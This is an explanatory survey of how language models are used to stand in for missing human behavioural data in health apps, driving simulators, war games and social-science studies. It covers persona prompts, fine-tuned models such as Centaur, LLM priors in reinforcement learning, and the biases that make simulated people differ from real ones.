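# Using language models in place of missing human behavioural data in medicine, driving, defence simulation and social science

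## What human data are missing and why language models are asked to supply them

Many systems that deal with people depend on records of how people behave. A health app uses them to choose its next message, a driving simulator uses them to steer the other cars, and a war game uses them to play the opposing commander. Social scientists use them to find out whether a leaflet changes minds. Where the records do not exist, some designers now generate substitutes with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. These substitutes have names such as "silicon samples" and "synthetic participants", and researchers disagree about when to rely on them.

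Suppose a designer is building an app to help people stop smoking. Every few days the app will suggest a small activity that prepares the user for quitting. To persuade the user to do it, the app can add a message that appeals to what other people do, to an expert's authority or to the user's own commitment, or one that helps the user plan when to act. It can also add no persuasive message. Which of these five options works best probably depends on whether the user wants to do the activity that day, whether something reminds them of it, and whether they feel they need it. These three yes-or-no answers give eight possible user states, and so forty combinations of state and option. For each combination, the designer would like to know how much effort the user will make and what state the user will be in afterwards, but the app has no users yet and therefore no data. Albers, de Groot and colleagues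 (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, started from this problem and had language models generate the missing records.

The designer lacks human behavioural data, which are records of what people did or answered in a particular situation. Theories of behaviour change offer plenty of general descriptions, such as "smokers respond well to encouragement", but Albers and colleagues point out that these theories seldom go into enough detail to predict the long-term effects of two similar options.

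Such records serve several purposes. The app's designer wants to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy by trial and error. It observes a state, acts, receives a score and adjusts. The score comes from a reward function, which here would measure the user's effort. A policy can also be learned by imitating people, which requires demonstrations, recorded sequences of situations and human actions. The builder of a driving simulator needs records to fill the road with drivers who brake and merge as people do. The social scientist needs them to estimate a leaflet's effect on the people who read it.

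### Why the records are missing

Games and robotics can often do without human records because a machine can practise in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training in which crashes did no harm. But when a system learns by interacting with people, each poor choice may harm or burden someone, and users who get fed up delete the app, so the system can no longer learn from them. Old data are of limited help because users differ from one deployment to the next and the technology changes within a few years.

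The most common obstacle to collecting human data is money, and privacy is another. Data on related behaviour may exist but not be public. Some behaviour is rare or dangerous. For example, ordinary traffic recordings contain few crashes, and researchers may not stage crashes to see what drivers do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists further gaps that researchers hope to fill with models, including elites and small minorities who rarely join studies, people in the past, attitudes in the future, and variants of the Stanford Prison experiment that would put participants at new ethical risk. Data are also missing on what a commander would decide in a war that has never been fought.

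If data are missing only because they are expensive to collect, the designer can still pay for a small sample and compare the model's output with it. But no such sample exists for an event that has never happened, so the output can only be checked against data from a similar situation.

### What human records added in a cooking game

How much human data would have helped is worth asking before using a substitute. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this without a language model in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for a joint reward of 20 points. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games. They used half of these games to build a model of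 human play by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the human's next move in each recorded situation. They then trained an agent to score well alongside this model. For comparison, they trained two agents without human data, one by playing with copies of itself (self-play) and the other by playing within a population of three agents.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than those trained by self-play (p = .01) or population training (p < .01), and the overall difference between agents was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). It earned more than both in three layouts and about as much as the better of the two in the others. These tests exclude 41 games that Carroll and colleagues removed, including many in which the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included,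 the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06).

They explain that misjudging the other player does more harm in cooperation than in competition. In their worked examples, an agent that wrongly assumes a perfect opponent in a contest expects 3 points and gets 7, while an agent that wrongly assumes a perfect partner in a shared task expects 8 and gets 1. The self-play agents had learned habits that only their copies shared. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one.

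Later studies using the same game had mixed results on whether human data improve training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with 32 simulated partners, each saved at three levels of skill. With 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained on a cloned human model (p < .001). But in a harder kitchen with more recipes, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, found that the human-model agent was the best of the existing methods with 80 people. A new method that combined simulated partners with a little human data beat it by 43%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens, used no human data in training, and got the highest scores with 73 people.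 None of the methods it was compared with had learned from human data either, so the study doesn't show whether such data would still help.

Part of what the 2019 agent gained from human play may therefore have been variety. Carroll and colleagues had raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. A designer without demonstrations should consider whether varied simulated partners would be enough. They can be enough in the cooking game, because its rules are known and a computer can produce and score any number of partners. No such rules are known for how a smoker reacts to a message, so a designer may be tempted to use a language model instead.

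### How a language model comes to know about people

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, nearly all written by people. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author wrote more probable. Text is plentiful because, as the lay guide *Language Models* (2023) notes, people write and share it in public all the time.

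Predicting words well requires some grasp of who is writing. A forum post that opens with a third failed attempt to quit will continue differently from a clinic's leaflet. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can infer from a passage the properties of the person likely to have produced it, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then shape the text it generates. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula:

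p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker's hidden state (mood, beliefs and aims). The formula averages over all plausible speakers, each weighted by how well they fit the conversation. A model that has learned this average from enough representative text can write as a despondent smoker or a defiant one, depending on how the passage begins. It matters that the text is representative, because people who never write about quitting contribute nothing to the average.

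A second stage, post-training, makes the model helpful, safe and good at reasoning. It also gives the model a single consistent voice, so the speaker's personality in the formula no longer depends on the conversation and becomes that of an assistant. Kang and colleagues compared models of 7 to 24 billion parameters before and after this stage. Before post-training, human replies were about as predictable to the models as the models' own output, but afterwards human replies were markedly harder to predict. Post-training thus makes it easier to get at a model's knowledge of people by asking, but it can distort that knowledge in the model's answers. Most simulation work nevertheless uses post-trained models.

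A language-model substitute is any language model output used in place of human behavioural data. It may be a simulated participant, which is a model told to answer or act as a person of a given kind. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's earlier answers, interviews or records. A substitute may also be a set of numbers used as a prior, meaning what the designer assumes about behaviour before seeing any human data. Digital twins can bring back the data-protection problems that substitutes seem to avoid. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that building a twin from material about a named living person can raise such problems under European law.

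### What people ought to do, say they would do, and do

A language model asked how a smoker will respond to a message about planning might describe what the smoker should do, would say if asked, or does that evening. People who use models in place of human data tend to merge these three. Fidelity is how closely a substitute matches the human behaviour it stands for on a stated measure, so it is undefined until someone chooses which of the three the model should match.

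Post-training can make language models worse at predicting what people do in strategic games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of the same model before and after post-training, on predicting 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The version without post-training predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games and choices between lotteries, the post-trained version won more often, by about four to one and two to one respectively. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards behaviour that people endorse. This works well enough when people act roughly as textbooks recommend, but fails once they have a history with an opponent and begin to retaliate or return favours.

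People do not always do what they say. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that answers about a hypothetical moral problem differ more from actual conduct when the description gives less context. A model can widen this gap if it assumes people will do what they say. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used records of 42 students who played a game of cooperation and betrayal and could talk before each decision. Players sometimes announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, and they kept 40% of those announcements. Eight open-weight models estimated the chance that players would do so at 13% on average when given only past decisions, and at 69% when also given the conversation. Adding the conversation barely changed accuracy across all rounds with an announcement (73% to 74%), but accuracy fell from 65% to 17% on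 the rounds where players broke their word. The models were of modest size and ran with reasoning switched off, so the figures may not apply to stronger systems, but an average could hide this kind of error with any model.

All three targets are legitimate. A wellbeing survey is meant to measure what people say, and Kutzner and colleagues accept self-report as the right standard there. They object that the validation studies mostly compare models' answers with people's answers, when buyers of synthetic research mostly want to know what people will do. Psychology has little behavioural data to use instead, since by some counts they cite, only 6 to 18% of studies in its leading journals measure actual behaviour.

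### Four uses and their stakes

How much a model's wrong answer matters depends on how the designer uses it. It matters least in rehearsal, because the real people who take part afterwards will expose most of the model's errors. For example, a researcher may try a questionnaire on simulated participants to find confusing questions, or a staff college may test a war game before the officers arrive.

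A model can also help researchers choose what to test next. Luke Hewitt, a researcher quoted in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025), says he would simulate an experiment on climate attitudes or vaccine trust before running it, and use the results to supplement his intuition. Researchers still need human data to find out whether the chosen message works. But if the model ranks a good message last, they won't test it and so won't learn that it works.

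In supplementary use, researchers collect answers from a human sample and add a larger set of model predictions to make the estimate more precise. They use the human sample to estimate the error in the predictions and correct for it statistically. Hullman and colleagues consider this a sounder way to confirm a hypothesis than showing that a model matched people in one setting and trusting it in the next, though researchers must defend the assumptions behind the correction.

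That leaves sole replacement, where the model's output stands in for people and the decision is made before any human data follow. It is easy to slip into this use without noticing. Albers and colleagues consider using generated records as a warm start, to set a new app's first policy. At launch, that policy depends on the model alone, and human data supplement it only if the app keeps learning from its users. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in the synthetic-respondent business, observe that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory use to support forecasting.

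The setting matters as much as the use. A setting is high-stakes when the possible harm is severe, hard to reverse, or falls on people whom nobody sampled. A badly chosen message about smoking does little harm, and the app can send a better one next week. A treatment decision for an unconscious patient allows no second attempt. A driving system tuned on simulated motorists puts pedestrians at risk, and a war plan rehearsed against a simulated commander puts civilians at risk, though neither group contributed to the data. In these cases, the danger often also prevented anyone from collecting records, so the temptation to use a model as the sole replacement for human data tends to be strongest where an error would do the most damage.

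## Ways to turn a language model into a source of behavioural data

Designers use a language model to produce substitutes for human behavioural data in seven main ways, which differ in how deeply the model's output is built into the finished system. A researcher who asks for a simulated answer reads it before acting on it and may notice if it is odd, but perhaps nobody looks at output that guides the training of another system.

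### Personas and twins

The simplest method is the persona prompt, which gives the model a short description of a person to simulate, such as a 45-year-old nurse who has twice tried to stop smoking. The model's reply to a question or situation replaces a person's survey answer or response in an experiment. The designer can vary the description to build a simulated sample of any size.

Such descriptions convey less about a person than one might expect. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared 14,000 simulated participants, each built from the attributes of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, with those respondents on 15 attitude questions. The human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions (roughly, independent patterns of opinion), and the simulated answers varied along about five. The model seemed to apply a simple rule to a handful of the attributes.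 Repeating the questions doesn't restore the missing variety, because differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the variation in human answers that the attributes leave unexplained.

Personas also made little difference in experiments on decisions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants. Adding details such as age, nationality, education and diagnoses changed the fit to individual responses by a Cohen's d of between −0.02 and 0.02, where 0.2 counts as small. The models also had the participant's earlier choices in the session, so the test shows only what a description adds to those. Personas may still help predict a group's average response.

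A digital twin uses one person's records to predict how that person would answer a new question, so the researcher doesn't have to question them again. It cannot supply data on people nobody has interviewed. Hullman and colleagues cite twins that reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

### Centaur and other models trained on recorded choices

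Fine-tuning, unlike personas and twins, changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. The best-known example in psychology is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

They first turned 160 psychology experiments into plain text. Each document holds one participant's whole session: the instructions, what appeared on each trial, what the participant chose and what came of it. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. As a starting point they took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They froze these parameters and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the layer with an adapter computes

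Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only the matrices L₁ and L₂, and α scales their effect. Their shared dimension is only 8, so all the adapters together have just 0.15% as many parameters as the original model. The model predicted each document piece by piece, but only its errors on the participant's choices counted towards training, so it learned to predict those choices rather than the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

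Centaur takes the description of an experiment and the choices made so far, and returns a probability for each possible next choice, so it can stand in for further participants. Binz and colleagues tested it on people whose data they had held back from training. Centaur assigned a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 56% for Llama without the adapters.

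Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen cheaper alternatives to Centaur on Psych-101, taking 3 to 49 hours each. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. On eighteen new experiments, the larger models did clearly better. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on the new ones. The result on new experiments is the main concern, because a designer who lacks data is usually asking about something new.

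Critics had also suspected that models of this kind continue the pattern of earlier choices without using information about the experiment. When Oh and Gobet replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, so the earlier choices alone cannot explain their accuracy.

Psych-101 doesn't follow anyone from one experiment to the next. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) used data from 591 people who each worked through several of twelve tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model is a digital twin made from behaviour instead of answers. It predicted better than Centaur in every kind of transfer between tasks. Compared with an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, it gave the choice a person actually made a typical probability about a tenth higher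 in tasks where people learn which option pays, but only 1 to 3% higher in tasks about risk, categories or dealing with others.

### Predicted effort and next states

Albers and colleagues wrote prompts to generate the user records that a new health app lacks. The prompts described the study from the user's point of view, the user's current state and the option the app chose. In one example, the user sees little importance in preparing to quit, feels confident and doesn't much want feedback from a human coach, but receives it. The model predicts how much effort this user will make, from 0 to 10. In response to a separate prompt, it predicts the user's next state.

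A learning algorithm uses the records to estimate the reward for each action in each state and the chance of moving from one state to another. It then uses these estimates to compute the policy with the highest expected reward. The language model is no longer used at this stage, but its mistakes remain in the estimates. A mistake about the next state also affects the values of other actions, because an action's value depends on every state it may lead to. Albers and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and found fairly large differences between them, so a designer who tries only one wording won't know how much of the policy is due to that wording.

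### Demonstrations written by a model

A model can also produce demonstrations of a whole drive, game or session. It receives a situation, returns the action a person would take, receives the resulting situation, and repeats this until the end. The text replaces recordings of people, and a learner can be trained to imitate it by behaviour cloning. Binz and colleagues generated such sessions by feeding Centaur's choices back into it. In a game of repeated choices between two options with uncertain payoffs, the simulated players averaged 54.1 points and the human players 52.8.

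Small errors add up in long demonstrations. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model played Minesweeper with the position of every mine in its prompt, so it only needed to click elsewhere. It won 63% of the games that took 30 safe clicks and 30% of those that took 54. An error rate of 1.5 to 2% per click is enough to explain this. Errors are harder to detect in a simulated driver, because there is no equivalent of a Minesweeper explosion to mark the moment when it stops behaving like a person.

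### Reward functions written by a model

A model can also score behaviour instead of predicting it. The designer describes good or typical behaviour in words, and the model returns a score for each outcome or a short program that computes one. The score replaces human ratings, or a reward function that researchers would otherwise infer from records of people's choices. The effort ratings in the smoking app are different because they predict what a user will do, so a real user can prove them wrong. A score for "considerate driving" is a judgement, so checking it means asking people whether they share it.

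*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) describes an early version by Kwon and Sadigh, in which a language model scored qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as fairness. These scores were the learner's only reward, so the language model had to account for the whole game and its history, which limited the method to small settings with few steps.

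Mistakes in a reward function are also worse than mistakes in a demonstration. A model trained to imitate examples copies a flawed action about as often as it occurs in them, but a model trained to maximise a flawed reward learns to steer towards the situations that the reward overrates.

### instructRL: a policy that steers learning

Hu and Sadigh designed instructRL (2023) to keep the game's own reward and use the language model only to choose among strategies that score equally well. The models they used are now long out of date, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

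Their simplest test is a game called Say-Select. Five balls lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. Some are worth +1 and the others −1, and a ball that Bob has picked goes back as a −1. Alice sees the values but can only say a number. Bob doesn't see them, and either picks a ball or ends the game. Two programs that practise together can settle on any code, for example that "two" means ball five, and still score perfectly. A human partner would expect "two" to mean ball two. instructRL steers Bob towards that code as follows:

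1. A person writes an instruction for Bob: "I should select the same number as my partner."
2. At each turn, a simple program puts Alice's latest number into words, along with each action open to Bob.
3. The language model computes how probable each action is as a continuation of this text. Rescaled to add up to one, these probabilities form a prior policy, p_LLM.
4. Bob's learning program keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action. Apart from occasional random moves to explore, it picks the action a with the highest value of

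   Q(h, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | h, instruction)

   where h is what Bob has observed and λ is the weight of the prior.
5. The program updates Q from the reward that the game pays out, and the cycle repeats until the strategy settles.

The logarithm is zero for an action with probability 1 and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so improbable actions are penalised. For example, if λ were 0.25 and two actions had prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the less probable one would have to be worth about 0.69 points more before Bob picked it. If λ is zero, Bob learns from reward alone.

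Alice and Bob arrived at the natural code in all ten runs with the prior, but ended up with different codes in different runs without it. The 6-billion-parameter language model could not determine by itself when Bob should quit, so that part of the strategy came from the reward.

The prior here replaces a model of human play cloned from recordings, which in other games keeps a learner close to what people do. The second test, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, gives less clear evidence that it is a good replacement. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they have to give hints, and the agent was instructed which kind of hint to treat as a signal to play a card. Ten people averaged 18.7 points out of 25 with an agent whose instruction they had read, 7.8 with one whose instruction they had not read, and 9.8 with an agent trained without the language model, so the benefit appeared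 only when people knew the convention. The test supports telling people how their partner will play, but it doesn't show that the language model matched how people play by default. The method also requires situations and actions that can be described in words, unlike the joint angles of a robot arm, for example.

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, mix the two policies instead of adding a penalty:

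P(a) = (1 − α) π_learned(a) + α π_LLM(a)

With α at 0.5, the value they used in training, an action that the language model gives zero probability keeps half of its learned probability. Using the logarithm would rule that action out. The mixture applies only to the current move, and the planning program looks further ahead without the language model. They also trained the language model further on the results, and the combined system did well in text adventure games. This further training is of doubtful value when the model is meant to replace human data, because it teaches the model what wins rather than what people do.

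*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine, 2025) used a language model to adjust the policy of a physical activity programme to participants' own descriptions of their state. The test took place in a simulation where another language model wrote the descriptions, so it can't show how real participants would respond.

### How a prior and data combine

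Whichever method produced it, a model's estimate can serve as a prior that human data later correct. How quickly they correct it depends on its weight. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, use an idea that Good proposed in 1950, which is to treat a prior as the result of an imaginary earlier study. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the combined estimate is

κ/(κ + n) × μ + n/(κ + n) × p

where μ is the prior estimate, κ is the number of imaginary observations behind it, and p is the share of n real people who showed the behaviour.

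Suppose, with invented figures, that a designer uses a language model's output to estimate that 80% of drivers yield to a merging car, and gives this prior the weight of 40 observations. That amounts to 32 imaginary drivers who yield and 8 who don't. If the designer then watches 20 real drivers and 10 yield, the estimate moves to 42/60, or 70%. If 200 out of 400 real drivers yield, it moves to 232/440, or about 53%. With no real drivers, it stays at 80% whatever weight the prior has.

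The weight must not depend on how many answers the model has generated. If the designer generated 10,000 simulated drivers and counted each as a real one, the 20 real drivers would move the estimate only from 80% to 79.9%. Misra (2025), in *Foundation Priors*, points out that generated answers cost almost nothing and have no natural limit, so standard errors computed from them are meaningless. Misra adds that users revise their prompts until the output looks right, so the output partly reflects their own expectations. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) also rejects weighting generated and real data equally by default, because the weight should reflect how far one trusts the process that generated the data.

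A weight of forty observations may be far too high for simulated data. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey. A single randomly drawn respondent came closer to the true average than the simulated data did in 47.5% of cases, two respondents did in 60.8%, and 128 did in 97.6%. By that measure, the models were about as accurate as a sample of one or two people. With a weight of 2 in the driving example, the first 20 real drivers would bring the estimate down to 53%.

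Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how much weight to give simulated answers by using similar questions that people have already answered. For each of these questions, they compute a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. When k is small, the interval is wide and usually does. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's own average and starts to miss the human one. They choose the largest k for which the share of misses stays within half the error rate they will accept, both at that k and at every smaller one. They halve the rate because the human averages are themselves estimates. For yes-or-no questions, the chosen k can be read as the number of people the model is worth. The method cannot be used without human answers to similar questions.

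### Situations that the data never reach

The driving example treats all observations as relevant to one number. Real systems operate in many situations, and the data may cover only some of them. Experiments by Six and colleagues show what can happen in the situations the data doesn't cover. In their method, Pinductor, a language model uses a few demonstrations and a description to write a program that specifies how an environment changes after each action, what the agent sees, and what earns a reward. Pinductor scores the program against the demonstrations, has the language model revise it, and then uses it to plan.

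In one environment, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and stacks blocks. The gripper never pushes against the end of the row in the 780 steps of demonstrations, so they don't show whether it would stop there or reappear at the other end. The true rule is that it stops, but both rules fit the demonstrations equally well, so scoring could not separate them. Two of ten runs ended this stage with the wrong rule. The other eight had the right one, though Six and colleagues note that the language model may have been biased towards it from the start. Every episode that ran on a wrong program scored zero, while episodes with a correct program averaged 0.257, almost the same as the 0.259 achieved with the true rules.

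Practice in the environment did not reliably resolve this, although it could have. Three runs started with a correct program but learned the wrong rule during practice, and only one recovered.

Not every wrong assumption does this much harm. In another environment the agent must avoid lava, and half of the runs ended with a program that treats lava as impossible to enter, when in fact the agent can enter it and die. These runs averaged 0.457, close to the 0.514 of the correct ones, because either rule keeps the agent out of the lava. The gripper's false rule did more damage because it made a shortcut seem possible, and the planner kept trying to take it. So a designer should check most carefully the untested assumptions that make an action look attractive.

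Human data also have gaps. Data from four hundred drivers on dry roads can't show how drivers yield on ice unless the designer assumes that they behave similarly in both conditions. A simulator can closely match its recordings even when its emergency braking comes entirely from a language model. Designers therefore need to count observations separately for each situation, because a total hides the situations in which the simulator still depends entirely on the language model's prior.

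### Choosing by data and access

| Method | Human data it requires | Access it requires | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | None | Text replies | Quick to try; suits group averages and draft questionnaires |
| Digital twin | Detailed records of each person | Text replies, and permission to use the records | Puts new questions to people already studied |
| Fine-tuned model | Many recorded choices in similar tasks | Downloadable parameters and a graphics processor | Gives a probability for every choice; strongest on familiar tasks |
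| Predicted effort and next states | None | Text replies | Suits apps with so few states and actions that a person can check the numbers |
| Written demonstrations | None | Text replies, one for each step | Suits short sequences in which the order of actions matters |
| Written reward function | None | Text replies | Suits behaviour that people can recognise more easily than they can demonstrate |
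| Steering policy | None, but the environment must supply its own reward | Probabilities or yes-or-no answers for each action | Suits tasks with several equally good strategies, one of which people expect |

"None" means only that the method will run without human data. A designer who has a few real records can include some of them in the prompt as examples. Albers and colleagues found that this was the only change of prompting style that helped fairly generally, though it did not always improve both the policy and the estimates behind it.

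Downloadable parameters are useful even without fine-tuning, because they often include the version of a model from before post-training. In the 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues, that version fitted human responses better than the post-trained one in almost every case. The gap, measured by Cohen's d, grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Even small teams can fine-tune, since the adapter, the code and the Psych-101 data behind *Centaur* (2024) are all public.

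## Why text departs from behaviour

Whichever method a designer chooses, the substitute data come from a model that learned about people mostly from their writing. People don't write about much of what they do, and they tidy up some of what they do write about. Post-training then adds more errors. Knowing where an error comes from helps a designer predict which way it will skew the output and judge whether a remedy is worth trying.

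The cheapest remedy is to ask the model many times and average the answers. Suppose the answers miss the human value by b on average, and scatter around their own mean with variance σ². The expected squared error of the mean of n independent answers is then

b² + σ²/n

Collecting more simulated answers reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias. Suppose, for illustration, that people exercise for 3 hours a week, while simulated participants report 5 hours on average with a standard deviation of 2. A single answer has an expected squared error of 8, of which 4 comes from bias and 4 from variance. Averaging a hundred answers reduces this to 4.04, but even a million can't bring it below 4, because the mean is still two hours too high. The margin of error becomes very narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

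### What people leave out

People write for readers who already know a lot, so they skip the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats a standard example from language research: "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". If a model treats frequency in text as frequency in life, its simulated month of driving will probably have too many near misses and too few uneventful commutes.

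Kamath and colleagues studied models trained on captioned pictures, because the picture shows what the caption writer left out. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of images and captions from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". On tests of position, counting, negation and the order of events, open models scored 54 points below people on average, and neither larger models nor more data closed the gap. Asking caption writers for details they normally omit did help. For the same pictures, writers following the instructions used for two newer datasets mentioned number and position two to three times as often as writers following those for an older one, and training on captions that included such details improved the models.

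Other knowledge stays out of text because people can't put it into words. Few drivers could say at what closing speed they lift their foot off the accelerator. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people represent about 4,442 words. The match was closest for abstract features, weaker for sensory ones and minimal for movement-related ones. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features, which suggests that the cause is missing experience. Judging words is very different from braking, but the finding is consistent with driving tests in which models missed a speed cue that people use when merging. In a simulated demonstration, this error would probably appear as a sensible series of actions with the wrong timing, and rerunning the demonstration would only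 repeat it.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Language models learn what people do and what people approve of from the same text. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, separated the two with an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45. In one version, more hours earned better grades and the prompt praised the health benefits. In another, fewer hours earned better grades, and a third version had no grades. GPT-4's estimate of the average was close to the true average in all three versions, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted towards the better-graded end in the graded versions.

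People answer such questions in much the same way, so the shift may even be good imitation. But a designer who wants to know how many hours people spend glubbing still gets a wrong answer.

The same team also asked GPT-4 about 36 everyday habits, and its answers leaned towards the ideal for 24 of them (p = .033). This result is less convincing because 32 of the 36 spontaneous answers were numbers between 2 and 6, whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day. A tendency to give small numbers would often look like a lean towards the ideal, since the ideal number of lies or parking tickets is zero.

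In the glubbing experiment, asking GPT-4 for the average avoided the shift, but its prompt already contained the data. An average also gives the designer no individual records to train on.

### Whose writing it is

Some people write far more than others, so the model learns more from them. Few researchers can retrain a large model on a different population's text to isolate this effect, so most of the evidence is indirect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, cite two studies in which simulated answers matched real ones better for some population groups than for others.

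Kamath and colleagues cite earlier findings that people from different cultures mention different features when captioning the same picture, and that adding translated captions from other languages makes models better at classifying images. In their own tests, translated captions did not improve how models handled counting, position, negation or the order of events. Collecting text from more groups can therefore add details that only some groups leave out, but not details that everyone leaves out.

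When a group writes little, the model has to rely on what others write about that group. This may be one reason simulated polls exaggerate the differences between groups. Naming the group in a persona prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt adds no writing by the group's members.

### Polite, patient and all alike

A model keeps some of the helpful manner it acquires in post-training when it plays someone else. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, from a benchmark that normally uses a language model as the customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead, then ran 31 language-model customers on the same tasks with the same service agent.

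When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the customer, it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Its turns were short 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers tended to suggest another way forward. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. This made the job easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

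The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

The people in this study were playing a part, so they may not have behaved quite like real customers. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendencies when comparing simulations with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while models with a persona prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more praise, expressed more joy and revealed more about themselves.

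Lack of variety is a separate problem from politeness. A simulation with the right average politeness would still mislead designers if every customer were equally polite, because designers often need to know about the few angry ones. In gambling and card-sorting tasks, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' answers varied less than people's and barely changed with demographic details. As with the personas built from the European Social Survey, a larger simulated sample doesn't restore the missing variety.

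Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the manner with a prompt based on their own findings. To judge the result, they used an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores: four for conversational habits, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for the ratings. Each habit score is an average over several measures. For a measure with the value M in the simulation and H among people, the score is

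100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, scores about 48 for politeness. With the new prompt, GPT-5-mini came closer to people on some measures, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks tested, and its error in predicting the agent's success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This shows that correcting one habit can make others worse, although the trial was small and tested only one prompt, so other prompts may do better.

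### People as better reasoners than they are

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 2024 models overrate human rationality, using people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. At least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. The textbook answer is the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with that answer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the textbook answer and 0.61 with what people chose.

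Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that editing may be part of the cause, since repeated correction removes faulty reasoning from books and articles. Another likely cause is training models to solve problems correctly.

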